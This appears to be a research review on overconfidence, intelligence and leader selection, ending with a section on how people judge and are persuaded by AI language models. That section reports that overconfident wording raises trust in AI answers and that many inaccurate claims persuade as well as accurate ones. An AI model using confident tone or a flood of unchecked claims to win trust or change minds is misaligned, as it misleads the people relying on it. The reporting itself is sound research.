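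Part of that drop is due to ordinary disagreement between viewers. The two sets of viewers' competence ratings correlated only .25, and their suitability ratings .43. Spearman's correction for unreliable measures raises the correlation between competence and suitability from .315 to .315 / √(.25 × .43), or about .96. So to the extent that viewers agreed about the silent clips, looking competent and looking like a leader were almost the same thing. A general impression that all the viewers shared would produce this pattern.

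The last two of the five studies are weaker evidence. In one, 254 Americans rated the remaining candidates in the 2016 presidential primaries, and were more likely to say they would vote for those they thought confident, whether or not they also thought them competent. But the same people supplied both the ratings and the voting intentions, so supporters may just see their own candidate as confident. The other was a computer simulation in which competent candidates became less likely to win once candidates adjusted to voters' taste for confidence. Its result depends on the researchers' assumptions.

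### What happens when people find out

Overconfidence might stop being an advantage once others notice it. The consultants in the hiring study tried to judge which candidates overrated themselves, but their guesses were unrelated to the quiz results (−.03). They identified 23 of the 58 overconfident candidates and wrongly judged 10 of the 18 underconfident ones to be overconfident. Candidates they suspected of overconfidence got lower average marks (−.28), though not lower marks for leading and deciding (.08).

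They may have done so badly partly because overconfident people believe their own estimates. Ronay and colleagues gave the quiz to 127 other students and paid half of them for matching their stated confidence to their performance. The paid students were about as overconfident as the rest, which suggests that they weren't exaggerating on purpose. But an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect of the payment.

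Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), cited by Ronay and colleagues, found that people still gave an overconfident person higher status after clear, objective information about his performance showed he was less competent than he had seemed. Ronay and colleagues suggest that observers may take confidence as a sign of potential even when they recognize that it is excessive. Observers may also be slow to revise their opinions, since memory tends to favour whatever fits their idea of a leader.

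Other research, including work by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), has found that people disapprove of those they perceive as overconfident. These findings can be partly reconciled, because the result depends on whom someone exposed as overconfident is compared with. In the résumé experiment, students with weak records lost 1.34 points on average. Among them, the overconfident students did slightly better than the others, but their confidence did not come close to making up for the weak record.

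But the viewers had the résumé from the start, so they never had to change their minds about anyone. A group that has followed a confident member for months may find it harder to change its mind, because dropping him means admitting a mistake.

### Managers chosen by lottery

Suitability ratings show whom people would choose as a leader, but not how well that person would lead. Records of real managers can be misleading on this, because good managers may get good teams and because the records cover only people already chosen to manage. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using a laboratory experiment with 555 participants at the University of Essex.

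Working alone, the participants first solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, did a set of Raven's matrices, and tried to identify emotions from photographs of people's eyes. They also played a game that measures *economic decision-making skill*, the ability to allocate limited resources well. Later they worked in teams of three, each with a manager and two workers. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to four different teams.

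Each team worked on the three types of problem for eight minutes, and its lowest score on any type counted as its overall score. A team with 9 points for numerical problems, 8 for spatial ones and 3 for analytical ones would score 3, and solving more numerical problems wouldn't raise its score. The manager decided who worked on what and could change this at any time, but his screen showed only the team's overall score. Each worker could see the score for the type of problem he was working on, so the manager had to keep asking the others where the team was falling behind.

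To separate managing from problem-solving, the researchers used the members' individual test results to predict each team's score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A manager's contribution is the average difference across his four teams. By this measure, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by .22 standard deviations. With the manager's own problem-solving included, the effect was .28, about the same as that of having workers one standard deviation better at the problems (.27). *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, claimed that good managers have roughly twice the impact of good workers, which the later figures don't support.

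### Managers who wanted the job

Before the team tasks, the participants rated how much they wanted to be a manager, from 1 to 10. In 20 of the sessions, those who gave the highest ratings became managers. In the other 19, the managers were chosen by lottery. When they gave their ratings, participants didn't know which rule applied.

Teams led by people who had wanted the job scored .13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were drawn by lot, or about .10 lower after adjusting for the members' abilities and other characteristics. If one team of each kind competed, the team with the lottery manager would win about 53% of the time. Lowering a team's average score on Raven's matrices by one standard deviation made about the same difference. (The article's introduction describes this as the effect of a manager with a lower score, but the estimate uses the average of all three members.)

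The published version, *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026) in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, says in its abstract that people who select themselves as managers perform worse. This is too definite, because the unadjusted difference has a p-value of .09 and a 95% confidence interval from .27 standard deviations worse to .02 better. The calculation also treats the 728 teams as unrelated, although each manager led about four of them. Accounting for this would widen the margin of error by about a tenth. Still, the data make it unlikely that people who want to manage are noticeably better at it.

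People with higher test scores wanted the job slightly more, if anything, so low ability doesn't explain the result. The traits most strongly related to wanting the job were being extraverted, willing to take risks and male.

Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation. When managers compared their performance with other managers' at the end, those who had wanted the job overrated themselves by .41 standard deviations more than those with no strong preference. They were especially wrong about their social skills. Among self-promoted managers, those who described themselves as better with people tended to be worse at reading emotions from photographs (a correlation of −.37). Those who scored higher on extraversion (−.23) or on self-rated political skill (−.24), meaning skill at understanding and influencing people at work, also tended to contribute less to their teams. Among managers drawn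 by lot, these correlations were close to zero.

Weidmann and colleagues suspect that overconfident managers focus on their own behaviour and pay too little attention to their teammates. They present these analyses as exploratory, so the explanation needs a separate test. If it is right, overconfidence helps people become leaders, by making them volunteer and by making others think them suitable, but it also makes them worse at the job.

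### Ability and the team's results

Managers drawn by lot are the best group for studying what makes a good manager, because neither ambition nor other people's opinions determined who was chosen. Among these 90 people, economic decision-making skill (.23) and the score on Raven's matrices (.22) were the only measured qualities clearly related to a manager's contribution. Extraversion (−.07) and skill at reading emotions (−.02) made no apparent difference.

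Among all 186 managers, the correlation for Raven's matrices was .25, the same as the 2004 meta-analysis found between leaders' intelligence and their groups' objective results. The match is partly luck, because the two figures contain different amounts of measurement error. Four short tasks measure a manager's skill only roughly. If a standard deviation of managerial skill is worth .22, lasting differences between managers explain only about 5% of the variation in a single team's adjusted score, and the average over four teams has a reliability of about .19. Correcting .22 for this low reliability gives a correlation of about .5 between intelligence and managerial skill.

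That estimate is very uncertain, because chance alone could have moved the .22 anywhere between about 0 and .4. Still, it suggests that a strong relationship can produce only a modest observed correlation when researchers see each manager lead only a few times. The task may also have favoured intelligent managers, since they had to keep track of three scores, three people and a clock. They didn't succeed merely by solving more problems themselves, because the measure of a manager's contribution excludes his own skill at the problems.

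Random assignment makes this evidence stronger than a correlation from ordinary workplaces. More intelligent managers could have got better teams only by luck, so teams did better because of who managed them. A quality that goes with intelligence, such as education, may still be responsible instead. This is less likely because the relationship remained after adjustment for education, work experience, personality and several other characteristics.

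The researchers also found that good managers kept their workers motivated, gave them tasks that suited their skills and noticed which type of problem was holding the team back. Managers one standard deviation better than average made about half as many monitoring errors as the others.

Weidmann and colleagues estimate that managers chosen for their economic decision-making skill would be 0.7 standard deviations better than managers chosen because they most wanted the job. This estimate is probably too high, because they used the same 90 people to identify which skill mattered and to estimate how much selecting on it would help.

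### Would a group elect its ablest member?

Volunteering to lead and being accepted as leader are separate steps, as in Prüfer's studies, and the Essex experiment covers only the first. None of its teams elected a manager, so it can't show whether a vote would have worked better than selecting managers by ambition or by lottery.

The accuracy of people's judgements gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a team of three elects whoever seems most intelligent. The most intelligent of three random people is on average .85 standard deviations, or about 13 IQ points, above the mean. The person elected will be above it by 13 points times the accuracy of the group's judgement:

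| How the team chooses | Accuracy | Average advantage over a random member | Chance of choosing the most intelligent member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 IQ points | 33% |
| Vote, as accurate as partners on a speed date | .12 | 1.5 points | 38% |
| Vote, if ability shows and groups follow it | .32 | 4 points | 46% |
| Perfect judgement | 1 | 13 points | 100% |

Even in the more favourable case, a team that wants its most intelligent member to lead will usually elect someone else. If the team chose by scores on a good reasoning test, with a reliability of .88, its leader would be about 12 points above average.

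Choosing a manager by vote or by test would raise a team's score on any one task only slightly compared with a lottery. If intelligence correlates .5 with managerial skill, and each standard deviation of that skill raises the team's score by .22 standard deviations, a vote with an accuracy of .32 would add about .03 standard deviations and a test about .09. Voters may also look for other qualities that matter for leading, and people may work harder for someone they chose. Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their comparison of selection methods, which assumes that team members behave the same way however their manager was chosen.

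### Promotions and shop sales

To see whether employers recognize the skill they had measured, Weidmann and colleagues found LinkedIn career records for 73 of the managers from the experiment. Those who had managed one standard deviation better in the laboratory had received .16 more promotions per year, where the average was .25. The relationship held after adjusting for fluid intelligence, age, gender, ethnicity and personality. The sample is small and leaves out more than half of the managers, but the result suggests that employers reward managerial skill, or something closely related to it, once they have had time to see people work.

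The researchers also tested the store managers of a large South American grocery chain and compared their scores with 28 months of sales and other results. Economic decision-making skill was again the best predictor, and managers who scored one standard deviation higher on it performed .19 standard deviations better. The chain didn't assign managers to stores at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the experiment, but the managers had worked with their staff for far longer than 15 minutes.

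## Managers, executives and politicians

People who work under a manager for years have far more time to judge his ability than strangers in a laboratory. If groups want able leaders and the main obstacle is recognizing them, intelligence should matter more in working life than in a short experiment. But people may recognize someone's ability and still prefer a less able leader whom they can understand.

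### How much more intelligent than the group a leader can be

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton worked out this idea mathematically in 1985. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) explain his theory in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* The theory consists of four models, each adding an assumption to the one before.

The first model assumes that people defer to anyone better than they are at solving the group's problems. A person's potential influence is then the share of the group that he outscores. Simonton assumed a normal distribution and used an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16. In a group with an average IQ of 100, someone with an IQ of 100 outscores 50% of the members, someone with 116 outscores 84%, and someone with 132 outscores 98%. In this model, potential influence always rises with intelligence, but the second 16 points add less than half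 as much as the first.

The second model adds that people can't follow someone who is much more intelligent than they are. His solutions may be too complicated and his vocabulary unfamiliar, and he may seem aloof. Simonton put the limit at about one standard deviation, or 16 points. A person with an IQ of 132 can then influence only the members with IQs between 116 and 132, about 14% of the group. (He could simplify his message, but Simonton assumed that this would strike some members as condescending and others as unsophisticated.)

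The third model adds rivals. Members who are more intelligent than the leader can find fault with his ideas, so they count against him. If *z* is how many standard deviations a person is above the group's average, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*, then

influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

The first bracket is the share of members who are less intelligent than he is but can still follow him, and the second is the share who are more intelligent.

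| IQ, in a group with an average of 100 | Less intelligent members who can follow him | More intelligent members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | +7 |
| 116 | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | +11 |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | +2 |

The difference is greatest at *z* = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Leaders below that point have too many critics, and too few people understand leaders above it.

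The fourth model allows for groups with different average IQs. In a group with an average of 110, the best IQ for a leader is about 129. The best IQ is higher if the group has a difficult task. If members mostly want someone who keeps them on good terms, critics matter less and the best IQ falls towards half a standard deviation above the group's average.

Simonton's limit of 16 points is only a rough guess, but the peak hardly depends on it. If people could follow someone two standard deviations above them, the peak would move only from 1.19 to 1.35 standard deviations, though influence would fall much more slowly beyond the peak.

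A group like this wouldn't follow its most intelligent member even if it could judge everyone's intelligence perfectly. But the theory can't explain why the correlation between test scores and leadership is as low as .19. If the formula alone determined influence, influence would correlate about .94 with intelligence, because influence rises steeply up to the peak and few people are beyond that point. Counting negative values as zero lowers the correlation to about .75, which is still far too high. If the theory is right, it matters mainly for a small number of very able people.

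### How colleagues rate very intelligent managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on mid-level managers at multinational companies in fields such as insurance, food and banking. Each company's personnel office chose the raters, so that managers couldn't pick people who admired them. Most raters were subordinates, and the rest were a few peers and the manager's boss. A total of 2,905 people rated 379 managers on behaviours such as inspiring others, setting a strategy and helping people reach their goals.

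The managers took the Wonderlic test at the start of a leadership workshop, but some workshops had no time for it, so only 171 of the 379 have scores. (Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* gives the impression that all of them took it.) Those 171 averaged the equivalent of an IQ of 111. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the people the managers led had an average IQ of about 106, typical of office workers. On the usual scale, with a standard deviation of 15, the best IQ for a manager should be 18 points above that average, or 124.

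To test this, they fitted a curve of the form

rating = *a* + *b* × IQ + *c* × IQ²

with adjustments for personality, age, gender, company, country and year. If *c* is negative, the curve bends downwards. It was negative for all ten behaviours associated with good leadership, and for eight of them the result was at least marginally significant. For these eight, the average peak was at an IQ of about 120, close enough to 124 that chance could explain the difference. (The slopes that the article reports for particular scores imply a peak nearer 117, so the exact location is uncertain.) They found no such curve for bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions.

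The simple correlations between the test scores and the ten behaviours average just .12, so a purely linear analysis would have missed most of the rise among managers of ordinary ability.

The decline at high scores is less certain than the rise before it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 38 of the 171 managers were beyond the peak, and only about ten scored above 35 on the Wonderlic, an IQ of roughly 128. A correlation measured among 38 people has a margin of error of about .33, too large to show from these managers alone whether ratings fall or merely stop rising. The formula also produces a curve that has to come down somewhere, so the best-fitting curve might have turned downwards even if ratings rose and then levelled off, as in Simonton's first model.

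Even if the decline is real, it's gentle at first. The fitted curve is symmetrical around its peak, so a manager with an IQ of 129 would get about the same ratings as one with an IQ of 111, the average in the sample. So Scientific American's headline about people disliking really smart leaders is too strong. Its subheading adds that colleagues see such leaders as less effective "regardless of actual performance", but Antonakis and colleagues measured only ratings, not performance, and they point out that highly intelligent leaders may be more effective than their ratings suggest.

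The psychologist Paul Sackett, who wasn't involved in the research, told Scientific American that it would be wrong to conclude that companies shouldn't hire managers with high IQs. He thinks researchers should find out what these managers do that lowers their ratings. High intelligence seems to have no such drawback in most other areas of life. Brown (2021) compared ability in youth with later work, education, health and social life, and found no point beyond which higher scores stopped being useful.

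Antonakis and colleagues also discuss American presidents, whose estimated intelligence correlates .55 with historians' ratings of their performance. Earlier research by Simonton found that the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins, which would fit a theory that voters prefer leaders they can understand. But there have been only a few dozen presidents, and the estimates of their intelligence are not test scores. Scholars who admire a president's record may think him more intelligent because of it, a problem that also affects ratings of intelligence in small groups.

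### Swedish chief executives

Sweden has unusually good records of how intelligent its leaders are, because the military tested nearly every man at about 18 while service was compulsory. The men took the tests before their careers began, so being in charge can't have raised their scores.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, linked the scores of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to records of their later jobs. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Half of the chief executives of large companies (those with assets of at least $1.3 billion) were in the top 17% of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114 or more. Fewer than a fifth were in the top 5%.

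Psychologists also assessed the men's non-cognitive ability for the military, and this predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. Height was a weaker predictor than either. On all three combined, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5%. Unlike the cognitive test score, the psychologists' assessment partly reflects the impression a young man makes on others.

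Earlier estimates of chief executives' intelligence were higher. Adams and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Wai, who estimated that 38.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended a college whose admissions scores probably put them in the top 1% of ability. In Sweden, only 17% of large-company chief executives were in the top 4%. Fortune 500 companies are larger on average than the Swedish ones, so their chief executives may be more able. But Wai's figure is based on where people studied, and a famous college can make someone look more intelligent than a test would show.

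Founders are a useful comparison because nobody has to choose them. In the Swedish data, their traits averaged .1 to .2 standard deviations below those of chief executives of non-family firms. If the gap were the same for intelligence alone, it would be about two or three IQ points. We would expect a gap in this direction if companies choose partly by ability or by something correlated with it, although founders and hired managers also differ in what they want to do.

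Companies may well be responding to education. Adams and colleagues found that education explained more of the variation in chief executives' pay and company size than cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height combined. A board can see a candidate's degree but probably not the result of a test he took at 18. Intelligence helps people get degrees, so a company that looks at degrees will tend to select intelligent people without judging their intelligence directly.

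### Why leaders can be well above average when the correlation is small

The Swedish figures are consistent with the correlation of .19 between test scores and leader emergence, because few people reach top positions and those who do have usually had to succeed several times.

In a group of four, the member with the highest leadership rating is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the group's mean rating. If leadership ratings correlate .19 with intelligence, that member's intelligence is on average only about .20 standard deviations (.19 × 1.03), or 3 IQ points, above the mean.

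If the winners from four groups form a new group, and this process repeats, one person in 1,024 remains after five rounds. If the other influences on each result are chance and circumstances that change every round, that person will on average be about 14 IQ points above the mean. If the same other qualities, such as confidence, help in every round, the figure is about 9 points, because the winners increasingly stand out for those qualities rather than for intelligence. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company was about 14 points above average.

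Real careers aren't tournaments with groups of four, and the close match is partly luck. But the example shows that a correlation too weak to help much in predicting who leads a discussion can still produce a noticeably intelligent elite.

Intelligence nevertheless predicts very poorly which people will become chief executives. The top 17% of 1.3 million men is about 220,000 people, and almost none of them ever ran a large company. For every large-company chief executive, Adams and colleagues counted more than a hundred men in managerial jobs who had better combinations of traits than the median large-company chief executive but didn't become one during the seven years. Some of them may not have wanted the job. According to Science Norway, the researchers suspect that many of the most able people don't think the pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty.

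### Swedish politicians

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found that politics in Sweden attracted more able people, even though those with good careers elsewhere have more to give up. They matched records of candidates in national and municipal elections from 1982 to 2010 with military test results for men born between 1951 and 1980, and used earnings to estimate ability in the whole population, including women.

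Politicians were, on average, more able than the general population. Municipal council members were more able than candidates who failed to win a seat, mayors were more able than council members, and members of parliament were the most able. Mayors and members of parliament exceeded the population average by about as much as people in elite occupations did.

Politicians also had higher ability than their siblings. This makes it unlikely that they owed their positions mainly to rich or well-connected parents, who would have helped their other children too. Their parents' incomes and social classes closely matched those of the whole population. Siblings can still differ in confidence, education and ambition, so the comparison doesn't show that ability alone made the difference.

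These results are weak evidence about whether voters can recognize ability, because Swedes vote mainly for parties, each of which ranks its candidates on a list. Since 1998 they have also been able to vote for one person on the list, but only a handful of candidates have won a seat this way against their party's ranking. The parties therefore mostly decide who wins seats, often after seeing people work for years. Of the members of parliament elected in 2010, 72% had previously won a seat on a municipal council for the same party. Dal Bó and colleagues find that parties tend to promote more able people, whatever their social background.

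Long acquaintance may therefore help parties recognize ability, as it seemed to help the employers who promoted good managers from the Essex experiment. Party members could also be rewarding skill at arguing a case, which is correlated with intelligence but isn't the same thing.

### British managers

A recent study of British employees appears to contradict the Swedish results. In *Predicting Leadership Status Through Trait Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Ability*, Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues (2025) analyzed test results from 6,247 people at various companies, 65% of them managers. The five parts of the test covered reasoning, word meaning, numbers, spatial ability and perceptual speed. None of them helped predict who was a manager once the researchers accounted for age, gender, education, working hours and *trait emotional intelligence*, which is how people rate their own emotional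 and social skills.

In an earlier study that adjusted only for age and gender, all five parts of the same test predicted management level. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that ability no longer predicted it in their study because ability overlaps with emotional intelligence in ways that overall scores don't show. Education, which they also mention, seems at least as likely an explanation. They cite Daly, Egan and O'Reilly (2015), who found that more able people were less likely to leave education early. In Zadorozhny and colleagues' data, having an MBA (a master's degree in business) roughly tripled the odds of being a manager.

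If intelligence helps people get degrees and degrees help them become managers, comparing people with the same education removes much of the effect of intelligence. The result then shows only that intelligence adds little among people with equal qualifications. Testing the five parts together also makes each look weaker, because they overlap and each estimate reflects only what the other four don't measure.

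Sociability, which includes being assertive and socially aware, was the strongest predictor among the self-rated qualities. One more point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of being a manager by 2.73, which would raise a 65% chance to about 84%. But people filled in the questionnaire after they already had their jobs, and running a team could easily make a person feel more assertive. People can also misjudge their social skills, as the managers who put themselves forward in the Essex experiment did.

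Zadorozhny and colleagues also cite the 2004 meta-analysis for a correlation of .65 between cognitive ability and leader emergence, but that figure is for perceived intelligence. The correlation for test scores is .19, or .25 with the range correction used for the .65. Their results therefore differ much less from earlier research than the comparison with .65 suggests.

### Faces and election results

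Parties know their candidates in person, while most voters know them only from posters, television and the news. Antonakis and Jacquart (2010), in *The Far Side of Leadership*, argue that people who know so little about a leader judge him by whether he looks like one.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2005 experiment by Todorov and others, who showed people the faces of the winner and runner-up in US Congressional elections and asked which looked more competent. They excluded a person's answer for any pair in which that person recognized a face. The candidate judged more competent had won in about 70% of races, even when people saw the faces for only one second. The judgements also correlated .44 with the margin of victory, which means they account for about 19% of the variation in margins.

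The participants also judged the faces for intelligence, leadership, honesty, trustworthiness, likability and charisma. When the researchers analyzed all the judgements together, only competence predicted the results. So the experiment is about looking capable in general, and looking intelligent may be just part of that.

A success rate of 70% is about what a correlation of .60 would produce, so apparent competence predicts elections roughly as well as perceived intelligence predicts leadership in groups. Same-rater bias can't have inflated this result, though, because the people judging the faces weren't the voters.

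Media coverage might affect how competent candidates look, because winners appear in the news more often and a vaguely familiar face can seem more competent. To avoid this, Antonakis and Dalgas (2009) showed Swiss students pairs of candidates from French parliamentary elections held when the students were in their early teens. The students picked the winner 72% of the time. The researchers then had 681 children aged 5 to 13 play a game about sailing from Troy to Ithaca and asked which candidate in a pair they would want as captain of their boat. The children chose the winner 71% of the time.

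The choice of elections makes these numbers harder to interpret. Antonakis and Dalgas used only races that the incumbent had lost, to rule out an advantage for sitting politicians. This meant the winner in every pair was a challenger, so anything that makes challengers look different from incumbents would have helped people pick winners. For example, challengers are probably younger on average, and children might prefer a younger captain.

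It is also unclear whether looks win votes. Promising candidates have good reason to wait for seats they can win, and strong parties can attract better candidates. If these candidates also look more competent, or have better photographs, faces will predict election results even if no voter cares about looks. Many seats in Congress aren't close, so a small advantage from looking competent would rarely change who wins. A success rate as high as 70% in predicting winners from faces suggests either that looks have a surprisingly large effect on votes or that stronger candidates already looked more competent for other reasons.

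Antonakis and Jacquart reject the idea that competent people look competent and that voters are therefore right to go by faces. If it were true, they argue, elected politicians would all be highly competent, and they consistently don't appear to be. But a face could be a weak sign of ability, and voters who relied on it would still elect plenty of incompetent people. It would have to be a very weak sign, because in the photographs of twins, how intelligent a face looked correlated only .15 with IQ, and in Prüfer's studies how competent it looked was unrelated to intelligence. Even if voters chose entirely by which face looked more intelligent, a correlation of .15 implies that they would elect the more intelligent of two candidates just 55% of the time.

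Antonakis and Jacquart suggest that people may be born with a template for what a leader looks like, since children choose much as adults do. Research by Rule and others (2010) counts against a universal template. Japanese and American participants largely agreed about the qualities they saw in the faces of candidates from both countries, but each group could predict the winners only in its own country. The two groups seem to have valued those qualities differently.

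Voters may also rely more on looks when they know less about a candidate. Antonakis and Jacquart cite a 2009 study by Lenz and Lawson in which television made voters, particularly those poorly informed about politics, rely more on a candidate's image. Looking like a capable leader should likewise matter less to colleagues who have seen the person at work than to voters who have seen only the person's face.

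## How people judge AI systems and are moved by them

People who use an AI system such as ChatGPT usually see only its text, just as some voters see only a candidate's face. These systems are *language models*, programs that learn to generate text from enormous amounts of writing, and their text is fluent whether or not it is correct. Fluent speakers seem more intelligent but don't score higher on tests, so a fluent program could easily seem more competent than it is.

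### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell when a language model is right. They showed 301 people in the United States a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions ranged from easy to hard for the models, which got 50% to 63% of them right.

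A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can read but users don't normally see. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's usual explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59% or 60% of the time, about as often as strangers watching a film can pick the more intelligent of two people. On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

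For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and how long its explanation was. People trusted the answers more when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was longer. But people who read a long explanation were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw a single sentence without reasons. Unlike in the studies of speaking time, the researchers controlled the length, so the extra length clearly caused the extra trust.

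Trust therefore followed apparent competence much more than real competence. Honest wording can help, though. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates became more accurate.

Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. So people who know little about a subject can do better by following a system they can't judge than by overruling it.

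The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all several generations old. Current models would get many more of these questions right, so the same high trust would better match their accuracy. People may still be just as bad at spotting the remaining mistakes.

### Confident wording

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) isolates the effect of an AI's wording by hiding its answer. Participants saw a geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "It is most likely", then chose between using the AI's answer and looking the answer up later. Across languages, they relied on the AI more when the opening words expressed strong confidence than when they expressed moderate or weak confidence.

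People also respond to an AI's certainty when they can see its advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in decisions they had made with an AI's help. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made about half as much difference. Both effects are small, and the confidence ratings don't show whether people followed the advice.

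*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates *trust*, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is what people do. Its review of experiments reports that explanations can make people rely more on an AI without improving their decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when the sources barely support the answer. Earlier research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers. An AI system can therefore benefit from sounding confident, much as an overconfident job candidate can.

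### AI against debaters and canvassers

Changing someone's mind about politics is harder than getting them to believe an answer to a trivia question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at political persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were leading models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

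The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

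| Persuader | Number of people | Points gained compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to a debater's speed and message length | – | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | – | 13.9 |

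The AI's advantage went beyond averages. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with the AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers increased them by 7 pence. The AI's effect was three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be from about 2 to 12 pence. The difference of 15 pence between the AI and the canvassers is more certain,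 with a range of 11 to 18 pence.

All of this happened in text, between strangers, and with little at stake. Canvassers presumably learned much of their skill by talking to people, so they might do better in person.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

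When it could write more, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness. It would explain far less about any one person's change of mind, because averaging removes most individual differences. An earlier project led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also linked persuasion to the number of claims. That project assigned the AI's instructions at random, so the participants or topics are less likely to have produced the link. But instructions that lead to more claims may also change other things about a reply.

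The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. They were then as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Apparently each human claim was more persuasive than each AI claim, and the AI's advantage came from making so many.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only .05 with participants' sense that the persuader, human or AI, had "lied or made things up". At that correlation, the less accurate of two persuaders would seem the less honest 52% of the time, whereas strangers judge intelligence from film much better than that.

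Participants were therefore responding to apparent knowledge. Appearing knowledgeable takes some real ability, because a persuader who makes 37 specific claims in 14 minutes must know a lot about the subject or be good at making things up. Some models were also more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

The AI's success doesn't seem to have come from sounding certain. It used fewer emphatic words than people did, although it also hedged less, and its lead remained after adjusting for both. Confident wording makes people trust a short answer, but the amount of information apparently matters more in a longer argument.

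Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers again asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions, a median of 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

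The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the experiments can't show whether knowing would have made a difference. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. That research covered only single messages, and people might react differently if they knew their partner in a long conversation was an AI.

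### AI systems as advisers

Persuading one person in a conversation differs from being given authority by a group. Someone can change their mind about a policy after a chat and still refuse to let their chat partner decide anything. In a group, a would-be leader also has rivals, and each member can see whom the others follow.

People may go along with others because they think the others are right, or because they want to fit in. Psychologists call these *informational* and *normative* influence. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) separated the two by telling people exactly how reliable each adviser was.

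In the first study, 60 participants played an assistant doctor deciding between two illnesses. They saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three advisers, some human and some AI. Each symptom or diagnosis was right two times in three, so each doubled the odds of the illness it pointed to. For example, if the symptom and two advisers all pointed to appendicitis, the odds of appendicitis were 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A participant who cared only about being right should have given equal weight to human and AI advisers.

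The AI advisers had as much informational influence as the human ones. Participants gave human advisers some extra weight, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as normative influence. In a second study, where the advisers' accuracy varied, this preference for humans disappeared. Participants in that study gave too little weight to the advice as a whole, possibly because they had too much to keep track of.

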